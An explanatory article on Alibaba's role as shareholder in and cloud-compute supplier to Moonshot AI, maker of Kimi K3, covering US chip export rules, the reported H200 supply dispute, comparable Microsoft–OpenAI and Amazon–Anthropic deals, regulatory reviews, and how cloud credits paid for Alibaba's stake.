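# Alibaba as investor in and compute supplier to Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3

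## The companies, the chips and the report in brief

Moonshot AI is a Chinese company that develops the Kimi family of language models. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, is one of its largest shareholders, sells it computing capacity and competes with it through its own Qwen models. On 31 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Moonshot can use about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips under an agreement with Alibaba. Unnamed sources identified the chips as H200s, a Hopper model that Chinese companies can import only with permission from both Washington and Beijing. Alibaba called the alleged supply of H200s "completely groundless". The Next Web pointed out that Alibaba had denied supplying that type of chip but had not denied the agreement itself.

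Accounts differ on how Moonshot used the chips. Reuters, summarising Bloomberg, described them as a key portion of the computing behind the Kimi models. The Next Web wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the large model it had released two weeks earlier, on them. The second claim is much stronger and does not follow from the first.

Alibaba has mixed motives because it both owns shares in Moonshot and supplies it with compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models). It gains when Moonshot's shares rise in value and when Moonshot pays its cloud bill, but loses when a customer picks Moonshot's Kimi over Alibaba's Qwen. Chips are scarce in China because US export controls require a licence to sell advanced ones there, so Alibaba also has to decide how many go to its own researchers and how many to Moonshot.

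### Moonshot and Alibaba

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023 with fellow alumni of Tsinghua University. He had completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in four years, after which Apple tried to recruit him, according to his supervisor (The Wire China, 2025). He had also led the work on XLNet, an improved way of training language models, and the XLNet paper has been cited more than 10,000 times. He returned to China in 2019. The company's Chinese name comes from his favourite album, Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Fortune (2026) counts Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai among the upstarts of Chinese AI, as distinct from established groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

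Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on 17 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It is an open-weight model, which means that anyone with enough hardware can download the parameters and run them. In the launch post on its Kimi website, Moonshot concedes that K3 still trails two American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, but reports that it beat every other model in the company's tests. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's backers besides Alibaba include Tencent, which competes with Alibaba in cloud computing.

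Alibaba began as an online marketplace in 1999, and shopping is still its largest business. Its cloud division, Alibaba Cloud, rents computers to other companies, including Moonshot. Another team builds the Qwen models, which K3 now outperforms, according to The Next Web. Alibaba also owns a chip designer, T-Head, whose AI processors can partly replace Nvidia's. Alibaba tends to rent these processors out. When the state-owned carrier China Unicom chose T-Head chips for a data centre in Qinghai, Alibaba provided them through its cloud instead of selling them directly, the newsletter asiabits reported. Roy's *Alibaba launches 10,000-card AI cluster as China ramps up tech push* describes a similar project with China Telecom in Guangdong that runs on 10,000 of T-Head's Zhenwu chips.

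### What a model developer rents

A cluster is a large number of AI chips with networking fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, gives a worked example with an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The paper assumes 256 servers with eight H100 chips in each, 2,048 chips in all. Nvidia's NVLink connects the eight chips inside a server. Between servers, an InfiniBand network gives every chip its own connection of 400 gigabits per second. (This is a hypothetical machine, and Moonshot's real ones may look different.)

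The links need that speed because no single chip can hold the model. Developers spread its layers over groups of chips, and each group has to wait for the previous group's results. Models like K2 and K3 add a second kind of traffic because they send each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. The parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, largely determine how much computation it requires. K2 Thinking has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Moving data between chips leaves them idle part of the time. *Dion3* assumes a utilisation of 40%, meaning the run achieves 40% of the chips' theoretical speed, and calls that typical for models of this kind and size on H100s.

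These numbers are enough for a rough estimate of training time. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

days = operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400 seconds)

Training a model with K2's 32 billion active parameters on an illustrative 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so 2,048 of them at 40% utilisation would finish in about 41 days. This estimate excludes failed runs, experiments and the later stages of training, which together can take as much compute again or more.

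Inference, or serving a finished model to users, consists of small, independent requests, so a company can split the load among many separate groups of chips, even in different cities, and can use chips too slow for training. Memory is the main requirement. At one byte per parameter, K3's parameters fill 2.8 terabytes, the memory of 35 H100s or 20 H200s, and handling users' requests takes more. Moonshot appears to seek inference and training capacity separately. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes a company mainly after inference capacity that also asked about training clusters. The two kinds of work overlap in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model writes large amounts of text and learns from the scores it gets, because writing that text uses the chips much as serving does. A phrase like "the computing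 behind the Kimi models" could therefore refer to training, inference or both.

AI developers rent chips partly because buying them is expensive. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, 20,000 chips cost $500 million before networking, buildings and electricity. That is as much as Moonshot raised in January 2025, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. A big training run also uses its chips for only weeks or months, and a cloud company can rent them to another customer afterwards.

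Chinese developers also have a legal reason to rent computing power. Newsquawk's *Moonshot reportedly has a computing agreement with Alibaba*, a market commentary that cites no sources, calls renting the standard arrangement in China since export controls tightened, because cloud companies own chips that they bought before the rules or in compliance with them. The explanation is plausible, and it would mean that developers without such chips depend on companies that have them. Like any renter, a developer risks the owner raising the price or taking back the capacity.

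### The Hopper chips and the law

Nvidia introduced the Hopper generation of chips in 2022. Four versions matter for China, and US rules have treated each differently. The speeds below are Nvidia's ratings for the chips' server versions in 16-bit arithmetic, the kind most often used in training.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory speed | Link to other chips | When US rules allowed sales to China |
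|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Never without a licence (required since August 2022) |
| H800 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Early 2023 to October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Early 2024 to April 2025; with a licence from August 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | With a licence, under the eased policy of January 2026 |

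Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 around the wording of the US export rules. US regulators score each chip by multiplying its peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then made the H800, which is an H100 with slower links. A year later the US dropped the link-speed test, which ended sales of the H800. Nvidia's next chip, the H20, has a lower computing speed and scores about 2,370, low enough to pass. It kept fast memory and fast links, so it runs models well but trains them slowly.

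In April 2025 the US also required a licence for the H20, and in August it began granting licences. At about the same time, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

Much the same happened with the H200, on a larger scale. Donald Trump said after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 the US began reviewing applications case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, lists Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among ten approved buyers. The chips are made in Taiwan, and under the deal they pass through the United States so that Washington can collect a 25% tariff.

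Beijing then held up the H200 deliveries. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first chips arrived in August, under China's own case-by-case import licences. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong.

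On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company no longer ships licensed Hopper data centre products, a category that includes the H20, to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, adds that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no data centre revenue from China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips, far fewer than the Hong Kong estimate of 600,000. Either Nvidia booked most of the 600,000 in other quarters, or it has yet to book them, or the estimate is too high.

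The dates explain why the type of chip became the contested part of the Bloomberg story. Alibaba could have bought H800s or H20s lawfully during the periods when US rules allowed it. A stock of 20,000 H200s in mainland China in July 2026 is much harder to explain, since almost none had arrived with licences. Moonshot's launch post mentions H200s in a test of how well various models tune the low-level code that runs on a chip, but such a test needs only a few. The type also affects how much computing power 20,000 chips provide. The combined arithmetic speed of 20,000 H20s is about that of 3,000 H100s.

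The chips might also be abroad. For years US rules dealt mainly with where chips were sent and much less with who used them remotely. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, which the US export control office presented as a way to stop companies from getting round the limits through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese developers that rent compute overseas now have a licensing problem that they did not have in July.

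### Paying for shares with computer time

In an investor-cloud partnership, a cloud company owns part of an AI developer and also sells it compute. The cloud company can pay for part of its stake with cloud credits, which are prepaid rights to use its computers.

In a hypothetical example, a start-up has 80 shares, all held by its founders. A cloud company buys 20 new shares at $5 million each, which gives it 20% of a business valued at $500 million. It pays $40 million in cash and $60 million in credits that the start-up can spend only on the cloud company's services. The credits cost the cloud company less than $60 million because they are valued at its list prices, while it gives up only the cost of running the machines plus whatever another customer would have paid to use them. The shares are therefore cheap if the machines would otherwise have stood idle, but not if chips are scarce.

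Investors of this sort usually receive preferred shares, which put them ahead of the founders when the company is sold. If the start-up does badly and sells for $200 million, an ordinary 20% holding would bring in $40 million. With typical preferred shares, the cloud company would first get back the $100 million it invested, and the founders would get the rest. If the start-up sells for more than $500 million, the cloud company does better to convert to ordinary shares and take 20%. Preferred shares also often come with a veto over certain decisions, which the percentage holding does not show.

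Now suppose the start-up does well and sells 25 new shares to other investors at $20 million each. The cloud company still has its 20 shares, but out of 125, so its stake drops to 16%, which is called dilution. A diluted stake can still rise in value. Here, the 20 shares cost $100 million and are now worth $400 million.

Moonshot has sold new shares many times. Sacra puts its valuation at $2.5 billion in February 2024, $20 billion in May 2026, $35 billion that July and, reportedly, about $50 billion in October. A Hong Kong share listing is planned for early 2027. Moonshot raised $2 billion in the May round and $3.5 billion in the July one. If those valuations include the new money, shareholders who did not buy more saw their percentage stakes fall by a tenth in each round. The stake of about 36% that Alibaba had built up by 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what it owns now.

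## 2019 to January 2025: Microsoft and Amazon invest in the developers that rent their computers

Alibaba's deal with Moonshot follows a pattern that Microsoft set in 2019 with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Amazon made a similar deal in 2023 with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The American deals are much better documented than Alibaba's because competition authorities in the US and the UK demanded the contracts and internal papers. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, also later sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and made emails and board memos public in court.

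### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and cloud companies gave it cheap computing because they wanted to name it as a customer. GeekWire, a Seattle news site that read more than 200 of the court documents, reports that Amazon first supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million. In 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft, and OpenAI moved to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A year later OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives worked out the cost and declined, and OpenAI went to Google for that project.

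Microsoft changed its mind because of Google's progress. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked the board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. According to GeekWire's account of the memo, Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead by training models on its own infrastructure, and he wanted a customer that would push Azure with a "frontier AI workload". Bill Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own models.

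Microsoft invested the $1 billion in July 2019. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, which it did not disclose until 2023, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest another $10 billion. Much of this was computing time. The Information reported that the 2019 deal included so many Azure credits that OpenAI could train its models practically for free. *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023) reported a similar arrangement for the $10 billion round. People familiar with the agreement said that Microsoft had wired only a fraction of the money by November 2023, and that a significant portion consisted of cloud purchases, released in instalments. Neither report gives the exact split between cash and computing.

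The contracts also required OpenAI to run all its models and services on Azure, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Microsoft agreed to build a series of supercomputers, and OpenAI had to buy their capacity.

On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced looser terms. For new capacity it kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not supply. It also allowed OpenAI to build more capacity with others, mainly for research and training. That made room for Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion. Microsoft remained the only host for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. (The two companies changed their terms again later that year.)

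Microsoft stood to earn money from OpenAI through payments for Azure, a profit share and a return on its equity investment, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), which reported from the trial of Musk's suit. *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal* (Muppidi and Holmes) describes a share of revenue, initially 20%, that OpenAI would owe even in years when it lost money.

OpenAI capped investors' returns at a multiple of their investment, with any excess going to the non-profit. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) takes its figure from planning documents of early 2023. The $92 billion is roughly seven times the approximately $13 billion invested. California Insider reported that the target would also grow by 20% a year from 2025. Hood had doubted in 2019 that caps of this size would constrain anyone. She expected Azure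 revenue to be worth far more to Microsoft than the capped return if OpenAI succeeded.

Microsoft got an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI kept the right to use and sell it. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. Microsoft never had a director on OpenAI's board, but under the 2019 partnership agreement, investors who had contributed more than half the money had to approve changes to the company's structure, mergers and other major decisions. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of these decisions.

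### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon accepted weaker rights. It invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Both investments were convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and these shares carry no votes. Amazon added $4 billion in November 2024. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, puts Amazon's total at $8 billion, compared with $13.75 billion from Microsoft to OpenAI and $2.55 billion from Google to Anthropic.

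Anthropic made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, its primary cloud provider. According to press reports cited by the FTC, it agreed in September 2023 to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years. It also agreed to use Trainium and Inferentia, AI chips that Amazon designed, for future models, and to help Amazon develop later versions of the chips.

The chips tie the two companies together more closely than the spending commitment does. Amazon does not sell Trainium, so a developer can run software written for the chip only in Amazon's data centres. Amazon gets technical advice from one of the few customers that train very large models. An unnamed cloud company in the FTC's study also valued its partnership as a way to stop a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

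None of the main terms is exclusive. Anthropic also sells its models through Google's cloud, and it reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion there, more than Google had invested by then. Amazon may consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. Anthropic must also tell Amazon first about any potential change of control, early enough for Amazon to make a counteroffer. This right appears in the CMA's summary of its decision but is redacted in the full text. Amazon had no votes with which to block a sale.

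### One dollar through the loop

By March 2024 Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which had reportedly promised to spend the same amount at AWS. Anthropic was therefore due to spend a dollar at AWS for each dollar Amazon invested, at an average of 20 cents a year. The table follows one such dollar, assuming that Amazon pays in cash and that AWS spends 60 cents to supply a dollar's worth of computing. In the last step, new investors buy Anthropic shares at twice the price Amazon paid.

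| Step | Amazon's net cash | Cloud revenue so far | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon invests a dollar | −$1.00 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Anthropic spends it at AWS over five years | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| AWS pays for chips, buildings and electricity | −$0.60 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| New investors pay double | −$0.60 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

Amazon does not record the original dollar as an expense, because it exchanged the dollar for an asset. When Anthropic spends the dollar at AWS, AWS records it as revenue and reports a profit of 40 cents. Amazon's gain on its stake is additional and involves no further cash. If Anthropic had failed after spending the money, Amazon would have lost 60 cents rather than the whole dollar.

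This assumes that AWS had spare machines. If another customer would have paid a dollar to rent them, the stake cost Amazon the full dollar.

A cloud company also has to build before it earns revenue, whereas the example treats costs and revenue as arriving together. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company had spent more than $100 billion on the OpenAI partnership, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft made $30 billion from OpenAI in 2 years*. That total runs to June 2026 and includes the $13 billion investment. Most of the rest went into infrastructure and hosting, largely before OpenAI had paid Microsoft anything for it. Microsoft's main risk was therefore building data centres for a customer that could not pay. One cloud company in the FTC's study was not very worried about this risk because it could rent the machines to others or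 use them itself.

When an investor pays in credits, no cash goes out and none comes back. Depending on the accounting, the investor may also record hardly any revenue. According to internal data seen by The Information, OpenAI generated barely any revenue for Azure in the years after 2019. The early credits gave OpenAI a great deal of computing but do not seem to have inflated Azure's sales.

Sellers often finance their own customers, as carmakers do when they lend people the money to buy cars. Vendor financing is ordinary business when the customer would want the product anyway and can eventually pay for it from its own income. Sales overstate demand when the customer would stop buying once the seller's money ran out. Around 2000, the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to young telephone companies, which used the loans to buy Lucent and Nortel equipment. Sales looked strong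 until the borrowers began to fail.

The useful test is how much of its cloud bill the developer pays with money that didn't come from the cloud provider. The published figures for OpenAI conflict. Windows Central's *Inside why Bill Gates expected Microsoft to burn $1B on OpenAI* cites reports that OpenAI spent up to $23 billion on Azure between 2023 and 2025. Microsoft had invested less than $14 billion, so if the top figure is right, at least $9 billion came from customers or other investors. But Quartz (2026) reports that Wetter put Microsoft's total revenue from the relationship at about $9.5 billion, all of which Microsoft's own investment could have covered. The two figures presumably count different things or different years.

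OpenAI had paying customers, with revenue of about $3.5 billion in 2024 according to the CMA. It also raised $6.6 billion that October from Microsoft and outside investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. The outside investors' money makes Azure's revenue less circular, but it is weaker evidence of demand than customers' money, because investors can stop funding OpenAI before its revenue covers its computing costs.

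### What the FTC's staff found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet to hand over their agreements, along with documents on strategy, exclusivity and competition. It acted under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and FTC staff published their report in January 2025. Staff removed many names and figures to protect business secrets, and often wrote that "at least one" cloud company did something without naming it.

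Staff found that the developers had to spend a large portion of each investment on the investor's own cloud, which the staff call "circular spending". One of the companies had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate and handled by different teams. Internal papers suggested that the two were linked at several of the companies. One cloud company's list of reasons for its partnership began with the chance of a large cloud commitment.

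Control rights varied from deal to deal. Some investors could advise their partner's management, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. In at least one partnership, the developer could not launch a new model on its own service before the investor's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers. Such a term gives the cloud company a say in when and how the developer sells its product, even without a board seat.

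Switching to another cloud is slow even when the contract allows it. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later. Developers may also have to pay to take their data out. Those that have used the cloud company's own chips must rewrite the software that controls the chips, since Amazon's Neuron software works only with Amazon's chips and Nvidia's CUDA only with Nvidia's.

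The findings on sensitive information matter most for a cloud company that has its own models, as Alibaba does with Qwen, because the developer depends on that company for chips while also helping it learn to compete. All three American cloud companies had their own models. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Some partners placed engineers in each other's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that Microsoft had the people, computing, data and rights to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared.

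The partnerships may also have left less computing for everyone else. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts used a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. In 2023, one cloud company said it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods.

FTC staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal or had harmed competition. Lina Khan, who then chaired the agency, nevertheless said in its press release that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, supported publishing the report but advised readers to skip the chapter on possible effects. He argued that a quick study of three deals cannot support broad conclusions about the industry.

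That is a fair objection to the predictions about start-ups being shut out, which staff themselves hedge heavily. It is weaker against the findings on spending, control and shared information, because those come from the companies' own documents.

### The companies' replies and the British reviews

The CMA asked only whether either investor had gained enough power over its partner for British law to treat the deal as a merger. The law distinguishes "material influence", the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, from control, the ability to decide it. A move from material influence to control can count as a merger even if nobody buys any shares.

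Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but denied that it had control. It cited OpenAI's partnership with Apple as evidence of the company's independence. OpenAI at first denied even that Microsoft had influence. In September 2024 it changed its position, describing the leverage Microsoft had over five critical inputs and giving examples of its use. The published decision redacts most of these details. OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft over computing and its own restructuring at about that time, so it had reasons to stress its dependence, as it had earlier had reasons to play it down.

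The CMA opened its inquiry because of events in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within five days. Before he was reinstated, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow. Microsoft also had financial leverage because, by Albergotti's account, it had not yet provided most of its $10 billion investment. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was influential but did not drive events, because most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to leave.

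It also found that Microsoft's role in choosing the new board was indirect and not decisive. In text messages that GeekWire published, Nadella and Scott rejected outright some of the possible directors Altman suggested, which makes Microsoft's role look larger. But they were responding to Altman, and the old board still had to agree to its own replacement.

In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. It considered the supply of computing separately from the investment, and found that Microsoft could use this supply to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The looser terms of January 2025 counted heavily against a finding of control. Since control had not changed, the CMA had no power to review the partnership, but it said this did not mean there were no competition concerns. Microsoft had first gained its influence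 in 2019, but the CMA had not thought the investment worth investigating then, and the legal deadline for doing so had long passed.

Amazon consistently denied having material influence over Anthropic, and the CMA never ruled on the point. The CMA can review a deal only if it passes one of two size tests. Anthropic's UK revenue did not exceed £70 million, and the CMA found no market in which the two companies together supplied 25% or more. It closed the case in September 2024. Two months later, the CMA decided in *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation either.

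## 2023 to 2024: Alibaba buys about 36% of Moonshot, partly with cloud credits

Moonshot was worth about $300 million when it raised its first money in 2023. Its early backers included HongShan, formerly the Chinese arm of the venture capital firm Sequoia, and the investment arm of the food delivery company Meituan. Moonshot opened its Kimi chatbot to the public that November. By late February 2024 Alibaba had led a round of about $1 billion that raised Moonshot's valuation to about $2.5 billion, people familiar with the deal told Bloomberg. *Alibaba leads record deal to create US$2.5bil China AI firm* (2024), the Bloomberg story as published by Free Malaysia Today, describes the round as the largest single financing round for a Chinese AI start-up. Monolith Management, an existing investor, confirmed taking part. Moonshot declined to discuss the details.

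In May 2024, Alibaba disclosed in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* that it had invested about $0.8 billion in Moonshot preferred stock in the year to 31 March 2024, for a stake of about 36%. Moonshot is the only company in the report's list of significant investments for the year. The entry does not describe the rights attached to the shares or the form of payment.

The filing does not quite match the press figures. A person involved in Moonshot's fundraising told The Information that the company was worth about $1.5 billion before the new money came in. Adding $1 billion gives the reported $2.5 billion, and at that valuation $0.8 billion buys 32%. For the same sum to buy 36%, Moonshot would have to be worth about $2.2 billion. Rounding does not explain the whole difference, since even $0.85 billion for 35.5% implies less than $2.4 billion. The filing gives "a total", so Alibaba may have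 bought some of its shares earlier at a lower price, or bought some from existing holders at a discount. The valuation in the press may also have been a little high. The 36% is more reliable because Alibaba published it in its annual report.

### How the credits worked

What is known about the credits comes from unnamed sources. Two people familiar with the deal told the Financial Times in May 2024 that just under half of the $800 million came as cloud computing credits. Alibaba declined to comment. The newspaper's story, reproduced as Futu's *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*, also contains the only description of the mechanism, which it attributes to one person. Assuming that the credits came to $380 million, the deal would have worked roughly like this:

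1. Moonshot issues preferred shares to Alibaba for the full $800 million.
2. Alibaba pays Moonshot $420 million in cash, which Moonshot can spend on salaries, advertising or anything else.
3. Alibaba puts the other $380 million into an escrow account, which holds money until the parties meet agreed conditions. Moonshot never receives this money.
4. Moonshot trains and runs its models on Alibaba Cloud, and the escrow account pays the bill.
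5. Alibaba Cloud records each payment as revenue.

The source said only that the start-up never gets the money and that the company can count the escrow account as incoming revenue. The timing in the last two steps is inferred from the American accounting rules that Alibaba follows. Those rules allow a company to book revenue only as it delivers the service, so the $380 million could not all have counted as revenue on the first day.

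The Financial Times contrasted this with Microsoft and Amazon, which it said transfer cash that the developer agrees to spend on their clouds. That overstates the difference, because Microsoft reportedly provided much of its OpenAI investment as computing too. Still, a developer that holds the cash itself can earn interest on it, withhold payment in a dispute, or even break its promise and spend the money with another cloud company, at the risk of a lawsuit. Moonshot could do none of this with money in escrow. Escrow also protects the investor if the developer fails, because the money would probably return to the investor, whereas unspent cash in the developer's account would go to its creditors.

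The escrow account probably also raised Alibaba's sales figures. Microsoft seems to have recorded little revenue from its early credits to OpenAI, but with an escrow account, a payment matches each month's use. The money starts and ends at Alibaba, but Alibaba does not consolidate Moonshot in its accounts, so Moonshot's purchases count as sales to an outside customer. They also count toward the separate cloud growth rate that Alibaba gives investors, which excludes sales to its consolidated subsidiaries.

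Paying in credits may also have made the stake cheaper than it looks. Assuming the machines would otherwise have stood idle and Alibaba spent 60 cents to supply each dollar's worth of computing, the credits would have cost it $228 million and the whole stake $648 million.

### The effect on Alibaba's reported growth

Alibaba's cloud division needed to grow faster, as its quarterly growth had averaged single digits since 2022. In November 2023 Alibaba cancelled a plan to list the division on the stock market, citing the US chip restrictions. Eddie Wu, who had become Alibaba's chief executive that September, took direct control of the division. Constellation Research puts the division's revenue for fiscal 2024 at $14.73 billion, up 3% on the year before.

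Credits of $380 million equal about 2.6% of that revenue. If Moonshot had used them evenly over one year, they would have added 2.6 percentage points to the division's growth, almost as much as its total growth in fiscal 2024. Spread evenly over two years, they would have added 1.3 points in the first year and nothing in the second, because they would have contributed the same revenue in both years. Once the credits ran out, the loss of that revenue would have reduced growth, unless Moonshot began paying with other money.

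Alibaba's filings allow a rough check on this. In them, Alibaba discloses how much cloud revenue came from certain companies it partly owns, but doesn't name those companies.

| Fiscal year (to 31 March) | Cloud revenue from investees (RMB million) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,826 |
| 2023 | 1,462 |
| 2024 | 984 |
| 2025 | 4,507 |
| 2026 | 9,415 |

Moonshot still had most of its credits when fiscal year 2024 ended. Even if the whole 2024 figure, which Alibaba converts to $136 million, had come from Moonshot, at least $244 million of the assumed $380 million would have been left.

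Spending by investees, the companies Alibaba partly owned, then more than quadrupled. It rose by about $490 million in fiscal 2025, or 3.3% of the cloud division's revenue the year before, so investees contributed about three percentage points to the division's growth. Alibaba reported cloud growth of 7% in the quarter to September 2024, and nearly half of that could have come from investees if their spending rose evenly through the year. Their contribution mattered less by the quarter to March 2025, when Alibaba reported growth of 18% and credited strong demand for AI.

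Moonshot's credits could explain about three quarters of the fiscal 2025 increase if Moonshot used them all that year. They cannot explain the fiscal 2026 figure, when Alibaba took in RMB9,415 million (roughly $1.4 billion) from investees. Either Alibaba had issued many more credits by then, or its investees were paying with money from elsewhere. The filings do not separate the two, so it is unclear how much of this revenue Alibaba financed itself.

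### What $380 million of credits could buy

Neither company has published the price Moonshot paid for computing, and any estimate of how long the credits would last depends heavily on it. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $380 million in credits would buy 190 million chip-hours. A cluster of 20,000 chips running day and night uses 480,000 chip-hours a day, so the credits would last 396 days, or about 13 months.

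| Assumed price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | 20,000 chips would run for | 10,000 chips would run for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 253 million | 17 months | 35 months |
| $2.00 | 190 million | 13 months | 26 months |
| $3.00 | 127 million | 9 months | 17 months |

The figure of 20,000 chips comes from a July 2026 Bloomberg report and is included only to give a sense of scale. Nobody has reported that Moonshot had a cluster of that size in 2024.

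Market prices in 2024 spanned this whole range. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* (2024) reports that monthly H100 rents in China began the year at RMB120,000 to 180,000 and fell to about RMB75,000 within ten months. These figures make sense as rents for a server with eight chips, which is how companies usually rent H100s. The article gives them as prices per chip, but that can hardly be right, because a month or two of rent at the early prices would have covered the cost of buying the chip. If the rents are for eight-chip servers, the price per chip-hour fell from between $2.90 and $4.30 to about $1.80.

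Older chips cost less per hour, but not much less for the same amount of computing. TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024) reports that small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, or 75 cents per chip-hour. An A100 has a bit less than a third of an H100's peak speed, so that price was equivalent to about $2.40 an hour for an H100.

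With prices falling this fast, the pricing terms of the credits could have been worth more than $100 million. If Moonshot could spend the credits at market prices, they bought far more computing in the autumn than at the start of the year, but Alibaba kept the benefit of the price drop if the contract fixed an early 2024 price.

Either way it was a large amount of computing for a start-up. Training a model of Kimi K2's size for 41 days on 2,048 H100s takes about 2 million chip-hours. At that rate, 190 million H800 hours would cover more than 90 such runs, or somewhat fewer once the H800's slower links are taken into account. If the credits were spent on A800s, Nvidia's export version of the A100, they would cover about 30 runs. In practice most of the credits would have gone on experiments, failed runs and answering users' questions.

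### Why computing could be worth more than cash

"Providing compute is actually more valuable than cash," a Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times. The scientist's reason was that it was very hard to get access to a cluster of 10,000 chips, and Alibaba had one. Since cash can normally buy computing, the claim makes sense only if a start-up with money cannot find the computing it wants.

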